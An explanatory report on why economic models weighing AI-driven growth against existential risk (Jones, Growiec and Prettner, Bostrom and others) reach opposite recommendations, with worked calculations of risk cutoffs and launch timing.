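# Why published growth-versus-risk models of AI reach opposite recommendations

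## What do growth-versus-risk models of AI compare, and what have they recommended?

Growth-versus-risk models of AI are formal models, mostly by economists, that weigh what advanced AI could add to people's incomes and lifespans against the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines such a catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, and the other authors use the term in much the same way. Much of this work responds to *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones that appeared in a journal in 2024.

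Growth-versus-risk models have variously recommended accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction, refusing a chance well below 1%, waiting a few years, and speeding technology up. The recommendations differ between papers, and sometimes between rows of a table in the same paper. How fast AI development should go became a practical question in 2026, when a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier", addressed it.

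### Welfare with AI and without it

Under most of the models lies a single comparison. A social planner, the economists' name for an imaginary decision-maker who cares about everyone's welfare, works out expected welfare in a world with AI and in a world without it, and takes the larger. Notes on a lecture that Jones gave in May 2023 for Markus' Academy, an online series from Princeton, put the AI side in words: the probability of survival times the utility from consumption. If launching AI carries a one-time risk δ, the planner launches when

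(1 − δ) × W_AI > W_0

where W_AI is welfare if AI goes well and W_0 is welfare without AI. Death counts as zero, so the branch in which everyone dies adds nothing. Setting the two sides equal gives the risk cutoff, the highest one-time risk at which the planner still goes ahead:

δ* = 1 − W_0 / W_AI

The cutoff δ* depends only on the ratio of the two W's. It is 50% if success would double the value of the future, and 4.8% if success would make the future 5% better. (Both figures are calculations from the formula, not published results.) The formula for δ* does not include the probability of a catastrophe, which public argument about AI tends to focus on. Two people could agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about launching it, because they disagree about the two W's.

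The models compare growth and risk using four groups of assumptions: utility (how much welfare people get from a given income or a longer life), growth (what AI delivers if it works), hazard (what form the risk takes, and whether anything reduces it) and the no-AI baseline (what happens to people without AI). A model's "recommendation" is what follows from these assumptions. Jones makes this point in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), where he cautions that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive.

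### Utility and the value of life

A model that counts death as zero needs a measure of how far above zero life is today. Jones takes his from the value of a statistical life, a standard tool of safety regulation. It is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not on the worth of any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US government agencies routinely use figures of about that size or higher.

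A typical 40-year-old has perhaps 40 more years to live, so a $10 million value of life works out to $250,000 a year. *The A.I. Dilemma* puts average consumption in the United States at around $40,000 per person, which makes a year of life worth about six years of consumption. Jones writes this ratio as v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c), which is the utility of being alive for a year, divided by marginal utility to convert it into consumption, then divided by consumption itself. The ratio of six is uncertain. Jones's 2025 paper puts consumption per person at $56,000, and dividing the same $250,000 by that figure gives about 4.5.

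Utility curvature, γ, describes how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The usual form is u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1, where the constant ū sets how much better life is than death. With today's consumption as 1 and a year of life worth 6, the formula gives these utilities (calculated here):

| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
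| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 |
| 55 | 10.01 | 6.98 |
| without limit | without limit | 7.00 |

With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to utility. With γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and utility never passes 7. Suppose AI would immediately and permanently raise consumption from 1 to 55, and without AI it would stay at 1. The calculated risk cutoff would be 40% with γ = 1 and 14% with γ = 2, and replacing the 55 with infinity would barely change the 14%. Any γ above 1 puts a ceiling on utility, which limits the risk worth taking even for infinite wealth.

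Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer values of γ above 1 because most estimates of individual risk aversion lie there. They concede that models throughout this literature use the same number to describe both how people spread their spending over time and how willing humanity should be to risk its existence, though nobody has shown that one value fits both.

The papers also differ in how they set the scale of utility. Unlike Jones, Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum subsistence level of consumption and measure today's consumption as a multiple of that minimum. They do not report the values that follow, which are calculated from their published cutoffs. The multiple is about 47,000, which makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption at γ = 1, about 430 at γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 at γ = 2. Two papers with the same γ can therefore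 place very different values on a life.

The models also add up welfare over time, and most discount it, so a year of life counts for less the further off it is. A year of life 50 years from now counts for 61% of a year today at a discount rate of 1% a year, and for 22% at 3%. Lowering the discount rate can make a planner either more or less willing to risk extinction. With AI growth of 30% a year and γ = 1, the risk of immediate extinction that Growiec and Prettner's planner would tolerate rises from 45% to 88% as the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%. With γ = 1.5, it falls from 0.28% to 0.08%. (Their commentary mentions only the rise, but their table has both.) The tolerated risk rises when utility has no ceiling because the AI world is furthest ahead in the far future. When utility has a ceiling, both worlds end up close to it, so a lower discount rate mostly adds weight to the centuries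 that extinction would wipe out.

### Growth, hazard and the no-AI baseline

The growth assumptions are high by historical standards. Jones mostly assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years, and he also tries an immediate "singularity" with infinite consumption. Growiec and Prettner take 20–30% as their central range. AI might also cure diseases and lengthen lives. The ceiling on the utility of consumption doesn't apply to longer lives, because a planner can weigh lives saved directly against lives at risk. The lecture notes from Markus' Academy call this comparison "lives vs lives", as opposed to "lives vs consumption". Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes this approach furthest, since its simplest calculation leaves out income and counts only expected years of life.

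A one-time risk is a single gamble at launch, while an annual hazard is a probability of catastrophe per year, so the total risk grows over time. At 1% a year for 40 years, the chance of survival is exp(−0.01 × 40), or 67%, so the total risk is 33%. (Simple addition would give 40%, which is too high because a catastrophe can only strike a world that has survived so far.) At 2% a year, the total risk over the same period is 55%. An annual hazard that never falls, however small, eventually makes catastrophe certain. The two kinds of risk are easy to confuse in *The A.I. Dilemma* because Jones uses δ for an annual hazard in his first model and for a one-time risk in his second.

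The effect of moving faster also depends on the type of risk. State risk accrues for every year spent at a given level of technology, as in a world that keeps nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes once, when a new technology arrives. Moving faster shortens exposure to state risk but does not obviously reduce transition risk. In some models, safety research, money or the passage of time can reduce the hazard, while in others it stays constant.

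The no-AI baseline gets less attention than the other three groups and probably deserves more. In the example above, unlimited consumption was worth a 14% risk at γ = 2 because the world without AI never got richer. Jones's second model assumes that world grows at 2% a year, which, with his effective discount rate of 2%, halves the cutoff to about 7%. The cutoff rises if the world without AI faces other dangers that AI would remove. At the same discount rate, removing an annual hazard of 0.1% would justify a one-time risk of 4.8%, even if AI added nothing to anyone's income (a calculation).

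Bostrom objects to comparing AI with Russian roulette, where not playing is safe, and prefers the analogy of risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people alive today, and leaves the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might come to exist, for later work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) take a quite different approach but raise a similar objection in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a revised version of their earlier paper. They object that a growing literature studies the tradeoff between growth and risk in settings where standing still is perfectly safe.

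### Four questions

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from papers answering different questions.

*The A.I. Dilemma* is about whether to use AI and for how long. Growiec and Prettner also study whether to build it and how much a planner would pay to avoid the risk. According to Bostrom, Tom Houlden's 2024 work summarises and extends Jones's, adding growth from sources other than AI and safety progress from pausing or investment.

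Bostrom writes mainly about when to launch AI. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) is also about timing, but of adoption across the economy. According to Jones's summary, they show that delay can be optimal when a technology has large benefits and large, irreversible costs.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner depart from the common comparison by looking for the rate of technological growth that minimises the total risk of catastrophe. They consider technology in general, not only AI. In the 2024 version, they warn that their simplest result applies when everything that affects the hazard accelerates evenly, and they leave open what happens when only some technologies arrive early. Their claim that faster growth can lower risk is therefore different from a recommendation to build AI faster.

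In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. As he notes, this question complements his earlier one. A planner can judge AI to be worth the risk and still spend a great deal to reduce that risk.

| Model | Choice it studies | Headline verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* | Whether to use AI, and for how long | Up to a one-in-three risk is acceptable with γ = 1; only a few per cent with γ of 2 or more, unless AI also lengthens lives |
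| Jones, on safety spending | How much to spend on reducing AI risk | At least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | How fast technology should grow | The growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | When to adopt a transformative technology | Delay can be optimal if the costs are irreversible |
| Houlden | Jones's choice, with non-AI growth and safety progress added | Brings in reasons to hold back that Jones's simplest model lacks |
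| Growiec and Prettner | Whether to build AI that takes over key decisions, and what to pay for safety | With γ above 1, accept almost no extinction risk; invest heavily in safety |
| Bostrom | When to launch superintelligence | Often soon, even at high risk, perhaps with a brief pause before full deployment |

An invented example shows how the choice of question alone can change the recommendation. Suppose success would make the future 5% better than a future without AI, and the one-time risk today is 3%. Launching now beats never launching, since 0.97 × 1.05 is 1.019, against 1. But if waiting three years would reduce welfare by half a per cent and bring the risk down to 1%, waiting beats launching now, since 0.995 × 0.99 × 1.05 is 1.034. And if safety spending could buy the same reduction in risk without the wait, the planner would give up about 2% of the future's value to get it. Three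 papers using these numbers could correctly recommend launching, waiting or spending on safety, depending on which options they compared.

That will not resolve every conflict in the table. Jones and Growiec and Prettner both calculate the highest one-time risk worth taking to get AI. With γ = 2 and AI growth of 10% a year, Jones's planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9% if AI does not reduce mortality, while Growiec and Prettner's accepts less than 0.001%. (For γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, Growiec and Prettner's text gives a tolerable risk of 0.0028%, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%, and recalculating from their formula supports the table.) Most of the gap between the two papers comes from the value of a year of life, which is 6 years of consumption in Jones and, by the calculation above, about 47,000 in Growiec and Prettner. Their discount rates and baselines also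 differ somewhat, but far too little to explain a gap of several thousandfold.

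## Why does Jones's AI dilemma paper accept large risks in some cases and reject small ones in others?

Jones's 4.9% comes from the second of two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the first, simpler model, raising only the annual hazard from 1% to 2% changes the recommendation from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to never using AI.

The equations and tables below come from the November 2023 working paper, not from the version of *The AI Dilemma* published in *American Economic Review: Insights* (Jones 2024). A draft Jones circulated in September 2023 has the same numbers in both main tables.

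### An AI that the planner can switch off

In the first model, AI raises growth to g = 10% a year and carries an annual hazard δ. The planner chooses only how long to use it. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Expected welfare is that probability times the utility of everyone's consumption from then on:

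EU(T) = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where N is the population and ρ is the discount rate. To keep the algebra short, Jones lets all of the growth and all of the risk arrive immediately, after which survivors consume the same amount for ever. T is therefore closer to an intensity of use than to a stretch of calendar time, although he describes the results in years.

The best T doesn't depend on the population N or the discount rate ρ, so the planner would choose the same T at a discount rate of 1% or 5%. A larger population means more people to enrich and more people to lose, which raises the gains and losses in the same proportion, and a lower discount rate also scales both equally.

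Some of the other simplifications favour AI. The planner can switch it off at any time, which ends the hazard but keeps the wealth. Consumption stays at today's level for ever in a world that never uses AI, so all growth counts as a benefit of AI. The assumption that the world without AI is perfectly safe counts against it.

To find the best T, compare the cost and benefit of one more year. The cost is a probability δ of losing everything, which lowers expected welfare by a fraction δ. The benefit is 10% more consumption, and how much that raises utility depends on v(c), the value of a year of life. Since v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c), a 1% rise in consumption raises utility by 1/v(c) per cent. At today's v of 6, a year of 10% growth raises utility by 10%/6, or 1.67%. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as g/v(c) is greater than δ, and the planner stops when

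v(c) = g/δ

Jones calls g/δ, the growth rate with AI divided by the annual existential risk, the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio. At δ = 1% the ratio is 10, so the planner runs AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six at the start.

The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because they have a better life to lose and less use for extra consumption. This is an old theme of Jones's. A 2016 paper of his argued that a society that gets rich enough may do best to slow its own growth, or at least to redirect innovation towards saving lives. How quickly v rises depends on γ. With today's consumption as 1, v is 6 + log c for γ = 1, 7c − 1 for γ = 2 and 6.5c² − 0.5 for γ = 3. To reach 10, consumption must rise by a factor of e⁴ (about 55) in the first case, but only by a factor of 11/7 in the second. These are Jones's results:

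| γ | Years of use at δ = 1% | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk | Years of use at δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 54.60 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

A 55-fold rise is far larger than the increase in US GDP per person since 1870, which is about 18-fold. It is comparable to the gap between American living standards and those of the least developed countries, which Jones puts at around 50 times. Expected welfare rises much less. With γ = 1, utility rises from 6 to 10, and multiplying by the 67% chance of survival gives 6.7. By this calculation, the planner accepts a one-in-three risk of killing everyone for a 12% improvement in expected welfare. With γ = 2, the improvement is 1.4%.

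At δ = 2%, the ratio g/δ is 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth, so the planner never starts, whatever the value of γ.

### What decides whether to start, and what decides when to stop

Jones concludes from this table that the outcome is very sensitive to both the hazard and γ. This is right, but the two affect different decisions.

The planner decides whether to start using AI based on the first moment of use, when v is 6, and starts if δ is below g/6, or 1.67% a year. This threshold does not depend on γ because Jones picks the constant ū separately for each γ so that v always equals 6 at today's consumption. Someone with log utility and someone with γ = 3 therefore agree about which AI systems are too dangerous to switch on, but disagree about when to switch the others off.

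With only two hazards in the table, the change from a third to nothing looks like a cliff. Filling in other hazards shows a slope. The rows for 1% and 2% are Jones's, and the others are calculations from his formula:

| Annual hazard | γ = 1: years of use | γ = 1: total risk | γ = 2: years of use | γ = 2: total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11.0 | 5.3% |
| 1.0% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
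| 1.2% | 23 | 24% | 2.9 | 3.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 2.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the planner with log utility accepts a higher total risk from the safer AI, at 0.5% a year, than from the more dangerous one, because the planner uses the safer AI for so many more years. For γ = 1 the formula reduces to δT = 1 − 6δ/g, so as the annual hazard falls towards zero, the total risk rises towards 1 − 1/e, or 63%. For γ = 2 the total risk never exceeds about 5.4%, at any hazard and any growth rate. (Both limits are calculations.) It is therefore a little misleading to say that log utility justifies a one-in-three risk without adding that this figure assumes a hazard of 1% a year, which Jones chose for illustration.

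Jones says in both the paper and the SIEPR article that AI's power and its danger may go together. In the first model, this makes no difference as long as the two rise in proportion, because only the ratio g/δ matters to the total risk. If one AI system produces growth twice as fast as another at twice the annual hazard, the planner uses it for half as long, ends up with the same consumption and accepts the same total risk.

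The agreement about when to start holds only for someone with average American consumption. Jones plots v against consumption to show how far other people might disagree. By calculation from his formulas, a person with γ = 2 who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would start at any hazard below 4% a year. A person with the same γ who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse any hazard above 0.77%. With log utility, people at these two consumption levels would barely disagree, with thresholds of 1.9% and 1.5%.

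Jones concludes that poor countries may be more willing to gamble on AI than rich ones. He suspects that the entrepreneurs who build AI are also more willing, because they may tolerate more risk than the average person. The model leaves out this conflict because it uses a single planner with average consumption. That is a problem because an AI system that kills everyone would also kill the people who would have refused the gamble.

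### How firm is the refusal at 2%?

Not very. The start threshold is g/v, and both g and v are uncertain by more than the gap between 1.67% and 2%.

The higher consumption figure in the 2025 paper by Jones, $56,000 per person, lowers v from 6 to 4.46, which raises the start threshold to 2.24% a year. A hazard of 2% is now acceptable. By calculation, the planner with log utility would run AI for 5.4 years, making people 71% richer at a total risk of 10%. With γ = 2, it would run for just under a year at a total risk of 1.9%. (At a hazard of 1%, the same change would turn 40 years and 33% into 55 years and 43%.)

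The available evidence doesn't settle whether the 2025 figure is correct and the refusal was a mistake. With consumption at $56,000, v is above 5 whenever the value of a statistical life is above $11.2 million, and the planner then refuses again. US agencies use $10 million or more, which could fall on either side of that threshold.

The growth rate matters just as much. Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10%, which he says gives it the benefit of the doubt. In a standard growth model in which ideas come from researchers, reaching that rate would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. If AI raised growth to 5%, the start threshold would fall to 0.83%, and the planner would refuse even at a hazard of 1% (a calculation). In his October 2025 slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones raises the more pessimistic possibility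 that AI is merely the latest in a series of great ideas, like electricity and semiconductors, that have kept growth at 2%. The start threshold would then be 0.33%.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) still considers an acceleration distinctly possible but expects "weak links" to slow it. These are tasks that machines cannot yet do and that hold up everything depending on them. The large gains would come only after AI had automated the vast majority of them. Jones adds that weak links may also make the dangers arrive sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm, as when someone uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. In his first model, slow growth (low g) and high risk (high δ) early on are the worst combination for starting AI.

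Jones calls his two values for δ "completely made up", and other people's can be much higher. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may impose at, for example, 1% a month. An AI system that stayed at that cap would have an annual hazard of 12%, about seven times Jones's start threshold. His planner would use it only if it raised growth above 72% a year (calculated from his model). The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the hazard in Jones's first model continues for as long as people use AI. Gan's scenario is closer to a one-time risk, since it concentrates the danger in a development period that lasts eighteen months at full speed.

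### A single gamble at launch

Jones's second model uses a one-time risk, so he doesn't have to choose a hazard. The planner can no longer stop partway and must either go ahead with AI or forgo it. That leaves only W₀ and W_AI to calculate in the formula for the risk cutoff, δ* = 1 − W₀/W_AI.

Welfare in this model is the discounted sum of the utility of everyone alive at each date. People enter the population at a birth rate b and leave it at a death rate m, so the population grows at b − m. Combining this with the discount rate ρ gives an effective discount rate r = ρ − b + m. Jones sets ρ − b to 1% and the death rate without AI to 1%, which makes r equal to 2%. Consumption per person grows at rate g for ever. For γ above 1, and with today's consumption and population both set to 1, adding everything up gives

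W = ū/r − k/(r + (γ − 1)g), where k = 1/(γ − 1)

The first term is the welfare a population would have if it lived at the utility ceiling, ū, from today onwards. The second subtracts the shortfall, since people start below the ceiling and approach it only as they get richer. Faster growth shrinks the shortfall but does not affect the first term.

Jones replaces ū with something observable. At today's consumption v = ū − k, so ū = v + k. Writing g₀ and r₀ for the world without AI, the cutoff formula (his equation 6, rearranged) becomes

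δ* = 1 − [(v + k)/r₀ − k/(r₀ + (γ − 1)g₀)] / [(v + k)/r_AI − k/(r_AI + (γ − 1)g_AI)]

This is easiest to follow with γ = 2, where k is 1 and v + k is 7. Growth is 2% without AI and 10% with it, and AI does not change the death rate:

- Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325
- With AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7
- Risk cutoff: 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

AI that raises growth fivefold, permanently, makes the future only 5% better. Jones repeats the calculation for other values of γ, for infinite consumption from the day of launch (an immediate "singularity") and for an AI that halves the death rate:

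| γ | 10% growth, death rate 1% | 10% growth, death rate 0.5% | Infinite consumption, death rate 1% | Infinite consumption, death rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

He uses 1.01 in place of 1 because the formula divides by γ − 1. Doing the sum separately for exactly logarithmic utility gives a cutoff of 36% at 10% growth. Between the first two rows the cutoff falls quickly, and at γ = 1.5 it is already down to 10%. (Both figures are calculations.)

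Growiec and Prettner take 0.7 to 2 as a range that comfortably covers reasonable estimates of γ. At γ = 0.7, utility in Jones's fast-growth case would grow by 3% a year, faster than the planner's 2% discount rate. Welfare with AI would be infinite, so the cutoff would be 100%. Within this range of γ, Jones's formula can therefore imply anything from refusing a 5% risk to accepting near-certain extinction.

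Jones writes that the first column of the table basically confirms the simple model, since 35% is close to 33% and 4.9% is close to 4%. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the 33% depends on the annual hazard and the 35% does not. The 33% is the total risk that a planner chooses at the 1% annual hazard Jones uses as an illustration, and by the calculations above it would be 50% at a hazard of 0.5%. The 35% is the most risk that a planner would accept in a single gamble. In both models, though, the risk a planner accepts falls sharply between γ = 1 and γ = 2.

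Jones's later summaries sometimes mix the two. The 2025 slides describe a one-time risk but give 33% as the cutoff for log utility. They also put the cutoff for γ of 2 or 3 at 2% or less, which matches the working paper's 1.9% for γ = 3 but not its 4.9% for γ = 2.

Changing v affects the second model much less than the first. Lowering v from 6 to 4.46 raises the second model's cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9% to 6.3% (a calculation), whereas in the first model, with log utility, it turned a refusal into a 10% gamble. Jones's 2025 paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question. With log utility, the planner would launch at either level of risk. With γ = 2 and no change in death rates, the planner would refuse at both, although 5% is only just above the 4.9% cutoff.

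### Why infinite wealth adds so little and longer life so much

The most surprising entry in the table is probably the 7.1%. With γ = 2, a planner would reject infinite consumption for everyone, immediately and forever, if it came with an 8% risk of extinction.

The numbers from the worked example show why. Infinite consumption takes everyone to the ceiling at once, so the shortfall disappears and welfare is 350. Without AI, welfare is 325, which is 93% of the maximum. Only 25 units are left to gain, and growth of 10% already secures 16.7 of them. For the case in which AI leaves the death rate alone, Jones gives a formula that separates the two reasons:

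δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

With γ = 2 this is 1/7 × 1/2. Utility today is a seventh below its maximum, and ordinary growth of 2% will close half of that gap even without AI, after discounting. A higher value of life, a higher γ or faster growth without AI lowers the cutoff. A higher discount rate or death rate raises it, because people then expect to gain less from slow growth.

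At γ = 1.01 utility still has a ceiling, but it is 106, nearly 18 times today's utility, so infinite consumption is worth a 93.4% risk. At γ = 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain annihilation. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics concentrates on γ above 1. This may amount to choosing his utility function by its conclusions, but that seems better than taking a function that economists fitted to ordinary choices about saving and risk and trusting what it implies about infinite wealth and the end of humanity.

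The ceiling also explains his comment in the SIEPR article that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity". That is roughly true for γ = 2 or 3, because both outcomes bring people close to the same limit. It is false near γ = 1, where the risk cutoff is 35% with 10% growth and 93.4% with a singularity. The ceiling also means that the correlation between power and danger, which made no difference in the first model, can be decisive in the second. With γ = 2, no increase in AI's economic power can raise the cutoff above 7.1%, so the risk from an AI that is both more powerful and more dangerous soon exceeds it.

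Longer life escapes the ceiling because the ceiling limits how good a year can be, and not how many years people get. In the formula for W, a lower death rate reduces r, which enlarges the first term. If AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy goes from 100 to 200 years and r falls from 2% to 1.5%. For γ = 2:

- With AI and longer lives: 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0
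- Risk cutoff: 1 − 325/458.0 = 29%

Most of this comes from the lower death rate rather than faster growth. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the calculated cutoff would still be 26%. Halving the death rate raises the discounted number of years lived by a third, and giving up a quarter of that larger total returns the planner to the starting point. This is why the entries in the columns with a 0.5% death rate are all between 26% and 31% for γ of 2 and 3.

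Jones says mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". If we add an ordinary death rate m to his first model, a person's chance of surviving T years is exp(−(δ + m)T), so only the sum of δ and m matters. A person with a 1% annual chance of dying would be no worse off with an AI that halved that chance but added its own 0.5% annual risk of death. Jones makes the same point in his slides, where he says each person dies either from cancer or from AI.

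Even small improvements in health have a large effect on the cutoff. Cutting the death rate by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, would double it, from 4.9% to 9.7%. If the death rate halved only 20 years after launch, the cutoff would still be 23%. And Jones's calibration may understate the effect. His value of a year of life assumes a 40-year-old with 40 years left, but a constant death rate of 1% gives everyone another 100 years, regardless of age. Setting the death rate to 2.5%, to match the 40 years, and letting AI halve it would raise the cutoff from 29% to 40%. (These are all calculations with γ = 2 and 10% growth.)

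The no-AI baseline is more open to criticism. Jones's world without AI gets 2% richer each year, but its death rate never falls, so only AI can lower it. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate as soon as AI would, W₀ rises from 325 to 438 and the cutoff falls from 29% to 4.3%, slightly below its value before the model included longer lives (a calculation). Presumably medicine would improve without AI, but more slowly. Still, to justify a risk of 25% or 30%, a planner has to believe that AI would lengthen lives much sooner than anything else could.

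It also matters whose lives the planner counts. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate means faster population growth for ever, and part of the benefit goes to people who would not otherwise exist. To show that the result does not depend on this, he gives an example with no discounting in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, and a utilitarian planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. The permanent speed-up in population growth is gone, but the planner is still counting a larger population. (He also tries much lower discount rates in the main model, and these push the cutoffs down if AI leaves death rates unchanged but above 90% if AI halves them.)

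### What Jones leaves out

Jones acknowledges that his model omits several things, including any extra weight on extinction. His planner treats a disaster that kills 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that including this difference could lower the cutoffs.

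In the second model, the equivalence arises because births are proportional to the number of people alive, so a plague that kills a tenth of the population also makes every later generation a tenth smaller. Real populations can recover from a plague but not from extinction. The results for longer life depend most on the assumption about births, because they come from weighing some people's ordinary deaths against the death of everyone.

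The model also omits safety work and delay. Investment in AI safety could lower δ, and it may be best to wait until it has. In the September 2023 draft, Jones wrote that the planner might want to lower the risk even below his cutoffs, depending on how effective the investment was. In the November version, he wrote that further reductions may at some point be impossible, and that calculations like his apply then. On that reading, the cutoff is a test to use after safety research has lowered the risk as far as it can.

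Jones's yes-or-no choice leaves out the option to delay AI, and this omission can matter even with Jones's own numbers. With γ = 2, growth of 10% and no change in death rates, a one-time risk of 4% is below the cutoff for accepting AI. Expected welfare is 0.96 × 341.7, or 328, compared with 325 without AI. If one year of safety work would cut the risk to 3%, waiting a year and then launching would give expected welfare of 331, by this report's calculation, which allows for the year of slower growth. The delay would double the planner's gain from AI, from 3 to 6.

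## Why does Bostrom's timing model favour launching early?

Jones's planner can accept AI or refuse it, but can't wait for it to become safer. Bostrom instead looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the longest expected lives. The main harm from delay is therefore that people keep dying of ageing, disease and accidents, which he puts at 170,000 deaths a day.

Bostrom writes about both AGI (artificial general intelligence) and superintelligence without defining either precisely, because he thinks the argument doesn't depend on the distinction. The equations and results below come from version 1.0 of his working paper. The version he posted on an online forum differs in places. For example, he writes in the working paper that it is "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise individual life expectancy, but in the forum version he calls this "plausible".

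### Forty years or 1,400

Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average if nobody builds superintelligence. This is roughly the global life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, which is a little over 30. With superintelligence, Bostrom assumes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. An immediate launch with a one-time risk x then lengthens expected life if

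(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit is 33%. If it would also make each year of life twice as good, the limits rise to 98.6% and 66.7%. These limits are risk cutoffs like those in Jones's second model, with expected life in place of welfare.

Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative figure, since superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill 20-year-olds. The limit barely depends on the exact figure, as 400 years would still give a calculated limit of 90%. The limit follows almost entirely from the premise that success would make lifespans many times longer.

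Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also be read as the expected fraction of the population that dies. On that reading, the formula would favour a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people, as long as the other 4% lived for 1,400 years. Someone could accept a 96% risk that everyone dies and still reject that launch, but the expected total of life-years is the same in both cases.

### Adding the option to wait

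In the timing model, people die at a constant rate m₀ = 1/40 a year before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. Launching today carries a one-time risk p₀. Safety work reduces that risk at a continuous rate r, so a launch after t years carries a risk of p₀e^(−rt). (In Jones's model, r was a discount rate.) Expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

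The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years.

To find the best date, compare the gain and loss from waiting one more year when the risk is p. Safety work lowers the risk by rp, which adds rp/m₁ years of expected life, and people also live through the year itself. But a fraction m₀ of them die before the launch and lose a (1 − p) chance of another 1,400 years. With safety progress of 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. At a risk of 20%, waiting a year then gains about 30.5 years of expected life and costs 28. At a risk of 15%, it gains 23 and costs 30. The gain equals the loss when the risk is

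p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

which is 18.6% in this example. The planner launches immediately if the risk is already below p* and otherwise waits until it has fallen that far, which takes

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

A planner who starts with a 20% risk waits about eight months, and one who starts at 50% waits 9.4 years. The starting risk changes only the length of the wait, because every planner who waits launches at the same risk, p*. Even a planner who starts at 99% and waits almost 16 years still launches at a risk of nearly one in five.

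The table below gives p* for several rates of safety progress, calculated from the formula, followed by Bostrom's waiting times. It corrects one error that a forum commenter found in his figures. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, Bostrom lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4 years.

| Rate of safety progress | Launch at once if risk is below | Wait if risk is 20% | Wait if risk is 50% | Wait if risk is 95% |
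|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none |
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

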